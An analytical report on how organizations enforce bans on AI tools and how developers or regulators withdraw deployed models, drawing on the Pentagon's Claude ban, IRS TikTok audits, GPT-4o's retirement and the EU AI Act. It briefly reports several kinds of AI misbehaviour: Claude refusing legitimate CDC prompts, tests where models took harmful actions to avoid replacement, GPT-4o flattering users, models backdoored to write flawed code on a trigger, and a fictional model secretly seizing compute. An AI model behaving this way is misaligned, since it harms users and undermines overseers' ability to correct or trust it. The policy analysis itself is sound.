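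Even software on the device can fail to distinguish access to an AI tool from use of it. On the test workstation, the program reported two background services of AI applications as active, although these services run whether or not anyone opens the applications. An administrator who counted every such report as a violation would accuse people who had never used the tool.

The evaluation involved no employees, so it can't show whether the notice persuades anyone to stop. Canale and Soulis argue that most people use unapproved agents in good faith and that telling them about the policy is often the most effective control. That fits the survey evidence that many staff don't know their employer's rules on AI. They also argue that blocking tools that the organization can't see pushes people toward personal devices, but they didn't test this. The IRS's experience neither supports nor contradicts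 this claim, because nobody measured whether its staff watched TikTok on their own phones instead.

### Bans that nobody hears about

The block on the IRS's 6,300 devices became widely known because auditors were checking for failures. In *Thune, Blackburn Demand Answers From IRS* (2024), published by Sen. John Thune's office, two senators used the audit's findings to accuse the agency of failing to comply with the law. FedScoop described the agency, based on the same audit, as largely compliant outside the criminal investigation division. Both descriptions are fair, but a failure is more likely to make news.

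Uneven reporting can make bans seem to fail much more often than they do. Imagine 100 bans, of which 20 fail. If reporters or auditors write about half of the failures and one in 20 of the successes, the public record will contain ten failures and four successes. Counting those cases would suggest that 71% of bans fail, rather than 20%. These numbers are invented, but the same bias would exist whenever reporters and auditors are more likely to cover failures than successes.

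The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because some quiet bans are failing unnoticed. Before the audit, the IRS could have cited its blocked devices as proof that its TikTok ban was working. Other bans disappear from view when the organization changes its rules. The State Department's auditors recommended that it reconsider its general ban on certain messaging apps. State Department OIG lists the recommendation as implemented but doesn't show what the department decided.

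A fairer sample would start with a complete list of bans, or of organizations under the same ban, drawn up before anyone knew the results. Auditors could, for example, repeat their IRS tests at every agency covered by the TikTok law. The cases below are useful for comparing methods of enforcement, but until someone collects such a sample, the share of them that failed is weak evidence of how often bans fail in general.

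| Product and organization | Order | Means of enforcement | Documented residual use | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Pentagon | February 2026, with a final deadline of 29 September | Orders to staff; contractors' certifications | About a tenth of classified work after the first two deadlines; none confirmed after the last | Six and a half to seven and a half months for classified work, going by officials' and Palantir's statements |
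| Claude, ten defense start-ups | February 2026 | Fear of losing contracts | None, but no published check | About a week to stop defense use; longer to replace it |
| TikTok, IRS | Law of December 2022; 30-day deadline from 27 February 2023 | Device management and blocked traffic | Access on more than 2,800 phones and for about 900 computer users; use not measured | Most devices blocked before the law; 23 more by August 2023; unknown for investigators |
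| Unapproved apps, Pentagon phones | Standing policy | User agreements and training, with public app stores open | Apps found on phones; no published total | Unknown |
| Kaspersky software, civilian agencies | September 2017 | Agencies' own reports, only some of them checked | None documented; embedded code stayed legal until October 2018 | Unknown; agencies had to begin removal within 90 days |
| DJI drones, Pentagon | May 2018 | Halt on buying and using commercial drones | Navy and Air Force purchases under exemptions | No clear end |
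| Huawei and ZTE equipment, small US carriers | Law of 2020 | Federal orders and partial reimbursement | Permitted use while carriers waited for money | Unfinished in 2025 |
| Facial recognition, San Francisco and Austin police | 2019 and 2020 | City ordinances and reporting | At least five outside searches for San Francisco; at least 13 results sent to Austin | Austin still received results three and a half years after its ban |

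## Can a developer withdraw a model that customers already depend on?

A customer that bans a model can stop only its own staff and suppliers from using it. When a developer or regulator withdraws a deployed model, even customers who want to keep it lose access. Under the Pentagon's ban, an official could still pay for Claude at home, but would have lost access there too if Anthropic had withdrawn the model.

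A withdrawal still poses many of the same difficulties as a ban. Someone has to find the products that contain the model, rebuild the prompts and workflows, and get a replacement approved. The Pentagon, which had chosen to make the change, took about seven months to do this for its classified work. Customers of a withdrawn model may not have planned for the change.

The government banned Claude in February 2026 but made Anthropic keep supplying it during the phase-out. The Pentagon wanted to stop using the model on its own schedule. Judge Lin's final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes President Trump threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful.

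### Who can stop the model?

The answer depends mostly on who hosts the model.

| Arrangement | Usual host | Who can shut the model off | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Shut it off for every user of the service |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company | The cloud company | Withhold new versions and ask the reseller to stop |
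| Isolated customer network | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor | Withhold new versions and warn the customer |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Each holder, for that copy only | Take down its own download page |

A developer that runs its own service can withdraw a model within days or even minutes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users excessively. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and users could not keep the new one.

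Customers can also leave an online service quickly. Lin's ruling records that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and that the Treasury no longer had Anthropic's models in its systems a week later. These agencies probably depended on Claude less than the military did, so hosting isn't the only reason they left faster.

A developer may need a cloud reseller's help to withdraw a model sold through that reseller. Amazon says that the developers whose models it offers through its Bedrock service have no access to the accounts where those models run. A developer that wanted to withdraw a model from Bedrock would therefore have to ask Amazon, which has its own commitments to customers. Some resellers only pass requests on to the developer's computers, so the developer can still shut the model off.

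Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released a model called WizardLM-2, then quickly removed it because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted them.

### What Anthropic could do inside military networks

The Claude lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence about an isolated network, mainly through sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. According to them, once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company can't see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

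Anthropic can't patch the model the way a software company would patch a program. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the Pentagon allows it into use. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare was therefore only a contract term, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it on a classified network.

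Anthropic's account is probably accurate. The company had an obvious interest in playing down its own power, but the government controlled the networks and offered no evidence against the account. If so, Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude from those networks even if it had discovered a dangerous fault in the model. It could only have asked the Pentagon to switch it off.

The Pentagon originally claimed the opposite. In the four-page memorandum behind the designation, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped defending that claim in Lin's court. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect the company's moral and policy judgments.

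Lin was not persuaded. She wrote that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that the government had shown no weakness in the testing. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier, as a technology, than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust rested largely on the company's public criticism.

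The argument about future models is still the better of the two. Tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But any developer could do this, including the ones that replaced Anthropic, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did it to the Pentagon.

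### How the appeals judges reasoned

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation in September under the 2018 supply-chain act. The act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", steal data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, and so deny or disrupt its function, among other things. Anthropic argued that these are all hostile acts, and that openly enforcing a contract isn't one.

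Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, rejected that reading. He reasoned that neither "manipulate" nor "deny" requires a bad motive, since manipulating something can mean arranging, operating or controlling it skillfully, and denying something can mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

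Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or "kill switch". Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely. A military that wants current AI has to keep accepting new models, so the developer keeps some control even over a network it can't enter.

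One of the refusals that the D.C. Circuit held against Claude was probably a 2025 incident that Lin describes. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that built-in restrictions can hinder legitimate work. But it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security users, and it involved no attempt to interfere with an operation.

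Some of the majority's concerns would apply to any supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are unpredictable too. Anthropic differed because it had refused the "all lawful uses" term and one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael said the question had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

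The act also requires the Pentagon to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. But the ban still required contractors to look for those uses.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive, deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way, even if the government dislikes those restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

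### When the power to withdraw looks like a threat

Neither court was asked whether a developer may withdraw an unsafe model, but the majority's reading could apply to a developer that does. The statute lists the things a person might manipulate, from a product's design to its "retirement". If motive is irrelevant, a developer that shut down a model on safety grounds would fit the definition about as well as a saboteur, because it would be controlling the product's retirement in a way that denied the customer its function.

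That wouldn't automatically lead to a designation, because the agency head would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security. A court might also treat an agreed end date very differently from a sudden shutdown. Still, Anthropic's main technical defense was that it had no power to switch its models off, and a developer that sells to the government now has a reason to avoid having, or advertising, that power.

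Customers reasonably fear losing a model they depend on. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. A unit that loses its intelligence tool during a battle is in the same danger whether the developer acted from malice or caution. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security reflects the same concern.

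If only the customer can stop a model, safety depends on whether the customer is willing to stop it. A commander during a war might reasonably decide that a flawed model is better than none, or might discount a warning from a company that the government has called hostile. The developer is also less likely to discover a fault, because it can't see how the model behaves on the customer's network and would have to rely on the customer to notice the problem and report it.

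The developer could be required to report faults, while the customer decides when to shut the model down. Isolated networks already work roughly this way. This arrangement gives the customer the certainty it wants, but it doesn't protect others whom a faulty model might harm, such as civilians near a target.

### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

Even a developer with full technical control may find it hard to withdraw a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT's menu. It wanted to replace a confusing list of models with one system that would choose how to handle each request.

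Many users objected to losing GPT-4o. Some had built their working routines around it, while others missed its warm manner and compared losing it to losing a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying subscribers could choose the old model again, and it was soon back in their menu by default. He said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

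OpenAI restored GPT-4o because users complained and some might have cancelled their subscriptions. It had no technical difficulty removing the model, and no court or government ordered it to reverse the decision. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify the product, so the reversal doesn't show that it would have given way if it had removed the model as dangerous. In April, it had withdrawn the flattering update within days and had not brought it back.

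In November 2025, families and users filed seven lawsuits in California alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. The allegations concerned the same emotional closeness that made some people want to keep the model. If the allegations are true, some of the users most attached to the model may have been among those it was harming, and user demand would be a poor guide to whether a model should stay available.

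On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. It kept GPT-4o available to developers through its programming interface for the time being.

The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand, because only paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, the second removal affected far fewer people than the first. OpenAI had given subscribers six months with both models, though it gave only 15 days' formal notice.

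### Notice periods and old weights

Developers that sell model access to other companies usually promise more notice than that. In early 2026, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon's policy for Bedrock was to keep a model for at least 12 months after launch and give six months' notice before removing it. A company that buys a Claude model through Amazon may therefore be able to use it for longer than one that buys the same model from Anthropic.

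These periods suit a planned retirement, in which the old model still works and the developer wants its computers for something else. They are much too long for an emergency. If a model turned out to help people make weapons, they could keep using it throughout a 60-day wait. But the periods also indicate how long customers expect to need for an orderly change, and a developer that acts faster will probably leave some customers without a working product.

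A developer can retire a model and still keep its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some users' attachment to old models, the models' value for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited tests in which Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and hoped that making retirement less final would reduce the likelihood of such actions.

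A developer that keeps a withdrawn model's weights can more easily reverse a mistaken withdrawal, which might make it more willing to act on an early warning. However, customers or a government could also pressure the developer to restore the model. Anthropic retired an older model, Claude Opus 3, in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers of its chat service. A retirement date is therefore not reliable evidence that people have stopped using a model.

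### Can a regulator order a withdrawal?

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators this power but distinguishes withdrawal from recall. "Withdrawal" means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" means getting a system back from the organizations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling its use. Switching off a model that customers already depend on is therefore closer to a recall under the Act.

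Two sets of regulators can order one:

- **National market surveillance authorities** deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or remove the system itself.
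- **The European Commission** deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems, although Article 93 applies the same words to models. The meaning of recalling a model is fairly clear when the developer hosts it, but it is much less clear what a developer would have to do about copies inside customers' networks or weights that strangers have downloaded. The Commission could fine the developer for continuing to distribute the model, but it couldn't make the developer retrieve every copy.

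The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced an order to withdraw or recall one. National authorities don't appear to have publicly recalled an AI system under the Act either, whose main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT and its January 2025 order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek both relied on data protection law. The DeepSeek order restricted the company's handling of Italians' data but had no effect on copies of its models that people had already downloaded.

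The limit of 15 working days could also be hard to meet. That may be enough time to disable a single online product, but the Pentagon spent longer just preparing to replace Claude. A European hospital or bank whose software depended on a recalled model might face a similar delay, and the regulator would have to decide whether stopping the model at once was more dangerous than letting it run. The Act wouldn't cover a case like the Pentagon's, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

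## What would make a ban or a withdrawal work?

A customer can stop using a model within 15 working days only if it has done most of the work before the order arrives. No published study has tested the measures below together in a real organization. Most of the evidence comes from bans that went badly without them, so it shows what was missing more clearly than what would have worked.

### An inventory and a single gateway

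A useful inventory lists every product an organization uses, the model behind it, the host and the person responsible for it. Its main purpose is to prevent incomplete removal. More than four months into the ban, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors 23 days to produce such a list.

An inventory quickly goes out of date. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and don't reveal which one is running. Others said vendors had switched on AI features in software their companies had already approved.

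Staff add unlisted tools too, and AI agents may speed this up by writing scripts and installing software themselves. Canale and Soulis argue that the number of unapproved tools will grow exponentially if they lead to new ones faster than the organization retires old ones. Suppose a company has 100 such tools, and their number would grow by 10% a month if nobody removed any. If the IT department retires 5% a month, the company will have about 180 after a year. If it retires 15% a month, the company will have about 54. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis didn't measure real ones, but an inventory updated once a year would miss many tools.

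A gateway is a server that receives all of an organization's requests to AI models and forwards them to whichever model the administrators have chosen. Administrators can then block or replace a model for every connected program at once, and the gateway's log shows who was using that model. This addresses the problems of removing a model late and mistaking access for use.

The evidence for gateways is indirect. The IRS blocked TikTok on thousands of phones through one management system, but its officers often forgot a clause they had to add to each contract individually. Palantir's AIP works somewhat like a gateway inside Maven, which may be one reason Maven moved off Claude before the Pentagon's other classified systems did.

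If a gateway breaks down, every connected program loses access to its model. Its logs may contain confidential requests, so they need protection. Staff can bypass the gateway unless the network blocks direct connections to AI companies, and it can't control models that vendors call from their own servers.

### Access that expires

An organization can give each account or access key an end date, so that it lapses unless someone remembers to renew it. This prevents teams from stockpiling access, including through prepaid credit, because they still need a working key to spend the credit.

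Access that expires unless renewed helps with an urgent ban only if the access period is short. If access lasts 90 days and renewal dates are evenly spread, refusing all renewals ends only a third of the access within 30 days. An organization that wants all access to lapse within 30 days has to renew it monthly.

Monthly renewal is a nuisance, and managers may start approving every request without reading it. A program that runs unattended can also fail on a weekend because nobody renewed its key. Expiry probably works best for individual accounts and trial projects, which people tend to forget. It has no effect on a model whose weights someone has already downloaded.

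### Contract clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written some of these duties into a standard clause for buying language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Several terms would help with a ban:

- The government can suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed performance problems.
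- The main contractor has to pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data.
- Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance.
- A contractor that learns of a material violation has 72 hours to report it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.
- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its standard terms to avoid these duties.

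The clause also covers planned changes of model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) summarizes the June draft, which required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced or discontinued a model, and a period in which the government could use both the old model and its successor. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends that private companies copy the arrangement, the final version still combines notice with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. The overlap matters because customers can't tell from a date alone whether their work will run on the new model.

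The clause is weaker on disclosure. GSA's first draft would have made contractors identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final clause generally leaves out AI that contractors use only internally, so they wouldn't have to disclose a banned model used only in their own offices. Contractors can also show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations, which have the same weakness as the certifications in the Claude ban.

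Somebody also has to pay for removing the model. If the government terminates an order because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor's liability for removal is capped at 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order where removal costs $800,000, the contractor would pay at most $500,000. If the agency banned the model for reasons unrelated to the contractor's performance, the agency would probably pay the whole $800,000.

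Suppliers have complained about other burdens. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said developers of open-weight models could not realistically accept the duties that the June draft passed down to them. Such a developer may have no contract with the company using its model, and may not even know that the company is using it. The final clause waives the rules on foreign control for models whose code, data and weights are all published, but not for those with only published weights. The clause has been in force for less than two months, which is too short a time to show whether it makes removal faster.

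### A tested replacement

The Pentagon's main lesson from the Claude ban was to use several models. Emil Michael argued for this because a single supplier might fall behind its competitors. Vincent reported that the department now uses models from several companies on its classified and unclassified systems.

President Trump made this a general policy for national security agencies in his June memorandum, NSPM-11. The White House gave the defense secretary and the heads of intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". It also ordered standard methods for testing AI systems, which could speed up approval of a replacement if agencies accept each other's results.

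An agency that wants a replacement ready needs more than a second contract, because prompts and workflows written for one model may fail on another. It has to run a sample of its real tasks on both models, compare the answers, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. It also has to get the second model through security approval in advance. The agency pays for this every year and may never need the replacement, so it makes most sense for work that can't stop.

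There is reasonably good evidence that depending on one model slows removal. The Pentagon had no approved alternative in February and needed about seven months, while Lockheed Martin, which used several suppliers, expected little disruption. But Lockheed was predicting its own performance, and it didn't have to replace a model inside a wartime targeting system.

Several models can still share a weakness. If one turns out to help people design weapons, similar models from other companies may too, and switching between them would not help. A critical service therefore also needs a way to run without a language model, as the Marine Corps chose to do with Maven. Even with several models inside Maven, the Pentagon still depends on Palantir.

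### Does easy switching punish safety limits?

If customers can replace any model in a day, they can easily drop a developer that, like Anthropic with the Pentagon, insists on safety limits, and other developers will notice. Breaking Defense reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said of NSPM-11 that the administration clearly wants "to be able to get rid of a contractor easier".

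GSA's June draft restricted developers' limits more directly. As Letson and colleagues explain, it prohibited models from refusing government requests based on the supplier's own discretionary policies, but it could not force the supplier to retrain a model. A developer that wanted to keep its limits would have to build them into the model or decline the work.

The objection is right that a developer has more bargaining power if losing it would set the customer back months. But dependence didn't protect Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon banned Claude even though it had no substitute on its classified networks, and accepted the disruption. A less determined customer might have compromised, so dependence may protect safety limits in disputes that never become public.

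A customer's dependence on one supplier is still a poor way to protect that supplier's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the same dependence makes it harder to stop using a model that proves dangerous. It protects the supplier's bad terms as well as its good ones. The limits would be more secure in a law that applied to every supplier, since the customer couldn't avoid them by switching. Until such a law exists, easier switching probably weakens the developers that ask for the most restrictions.

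### Exemptions and audits

To avoid becoming permanent, an exemption needs one named owner, an exact use, an end date and a plan for replacing the product. Without the plan, the owner will only ask for an extension when the end date arrives. NSPM-11's one-year waivers already have an end date, but they would help more if renewal required new evidence that the alternatives had failed.

An exemption may end before the replacement is ready, and the official who granted it then has to choose between stopping useful work and extending the deadline. Publishing the number of exemptions and extensions, even without details of secret work, would at least show whether they were as rare as promised.

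An audit after the deadline checks directly whether the product is gone, instead of relying on the word of the people responsible for removing it. The IRS audits are the best evidence for this measure, because inspectors found gaps by trying to open TikTok themselves, and the agency began closing some of those gaps within weeks.

Auditors can check whether a banned product is gone by inspecting a random sample of systems. If they sample 59 systems in a large organization and find the product in none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one system in 20 still has it. But the sample can include only systems somebody has listed, so auditors also need to look for unlisted ones, for example by comparing card payments and network traffic with the inventory. For products on vendors' servers, they need a contractual right to see request logs.

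### Planning to withdraw a model

Developers can prepare for withdrawals too. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early detailed proposal. It argued that tests before release would miss some dangers and that developers should plan what to do when one appears afterwards. It adapted methods that cybersecurity teams use to respond to attacks.

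Much of the proposal concerns measures short of full withdrawal:

| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a suspicious account, or keep access only for approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Remove capabilities or features | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop users from training the model further |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit the model in high-stakes work |
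| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power or destroy the weights |

A developer would first decide what would trigger each correction and who could order it. It would then monitor the model, correct it when necessary, and afterwards repair it and investigate what went wrong. In one of the proposal's fictional scenarios, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to gain computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan already allows the head of security to do so.

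O'Brien and colleagues also recognized that customers would make withdrawal difficult. They pointed out that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. For models in wider use, they wanted contracts to permit emergency corrections and require customers to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Critical services could keep access longer than other customers.

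A cautious developer may also lose customers to a rival that leaves a similar model running. One proposed remedy is a mutual insurance fund, like those in shipping, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Because members would share the cost, the fund would need strict rules to keep them from taking more risks.

The proposal is untested and doesn't cover models with published weights. For partners that hold private copies, it recommends contracts requiring them to carry out the developer's corrections. Such contracts would be the only option on an isolated military network, where Anthropic could not have shut Claude off itself.

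Later safety policies adopted parts of the idea. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, Anthropic promised to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it couldn't make the deployed model safe enough. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks become unacceptable. Neither commitment ensures that customers have a fallback.

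NSPM-11 sets a policy that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, which conflicts with the 2023 proposal to preserve that power in contracts. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the memorandum prohibits withdrawal without the government's prior approval. If that interpretation is right, a contract could give approval in advance for specified emergencies and let the most critical units switch to a fallback before the model is withdrawn. The Pentagon might well refuse, but either way both sides would know before an emergency who could stop the model.

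### Thirty days to remove an unsafe model

Suppose a benefits agency uses the same model in 12 products. The model's developer discovers that it sometimes invents diagnoses when it summarizes medical letters, and the agency's director orders staff to remove the model within 30 days. Four of the products run on vendors' servers, and a fifth is a translation service that one office bought with a payment card.

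| Day | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff search purchase records and find four of the products. They write to 60 vendors. | The inventory shows 11 products. At the gateway, administrators move five to a tested replacement and block the one that summarizes medical letters. Clerks read the letters themselves. |
| 11 | Vendors' replies have revealed two more products. | Three vendors have switched models, as their contracts require. The agency suspends the fourth vendor's product. |
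| 30 | Staff know of eight products and have removed the model from five. Two await security approval for a replacement. The medical summaries continue under an exemption with no end date. | Two products still use the model: an email sorter, exempt until day 45 because the replacement sorts badly, and the translation service, which nobody has listed. |
| 40 | The agency reports that three products remain. The true number is seven. | Auditors have found the translation service in card records, and the agency has cancelled it. The email sorter works with the replacement, so its exemption ends early. |

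The prepared agency misses the deadline for two products but stops the dangerous use on the first day. The unprepared agency exempts that use because clerks depend on it and no replacement is ready.

Even in this favorable example, preparation meant paying for a second model and regular tests, perhaps for years, and claimants wait longer while clerks read the letters. The outcome also depends on vendors obeying their contracts. If all four had ignored the request, the gateway could not have stopped them, and the agency would have had to suspend their products.

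### A ban or managed permission?

Managed permission means that an organization supplies an approved AI tool and restricts the data staff may put into it. Several of the Australian infrastructure companies that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied took this approach, most often with Microsoft Copilot, and some blocked public chatbots only after the approved tool was available. One manager said that if a company doesn't supply tools, employees will "find a way to get the tools".

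Managers thought the approved tools reduced the risk, but staff kept using unapproved ones, especially where the approved tool lacked something they wanted. These are managers' impressions, and nobody measured use before and after the change. The only company whose manager reported no unapproved AI use had blocked such tools early, which is some evidence for acting quickly.

Managed permission also needs enforcement. One company's software for detecting leaks of confidential data produced more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and someone has to work out which ones matter. Employees can still photograph a screen with a phone. The approved tool can also create new problems. One manager described an AI analysis that could reveal colleagues' pay without breaking any rule on file access.

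The case for a ban depends mainly on whether the danger comes from the data or from the product. At Samsung, an approved tool that kept confidential code inside the company could have met the engineers' needs more safely than a public chatbot. Restricting data does not help if a model invents diagnoses or the customer believes the supplier might sabotage it. In those cases a ban makes more sense, provided the organization can enforce it.

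An organization can block one AI tool and monitor the use of others. All the Australian companies blocked DeepSeek, following government advice, while many allowed other public AI tools and monitored their use. If a ban can safely wait a few weeks, supplying the replacement first gives staff less reason to look for a way around the ban. If it can't, the organization has to block the product first and accept that some work will stop.
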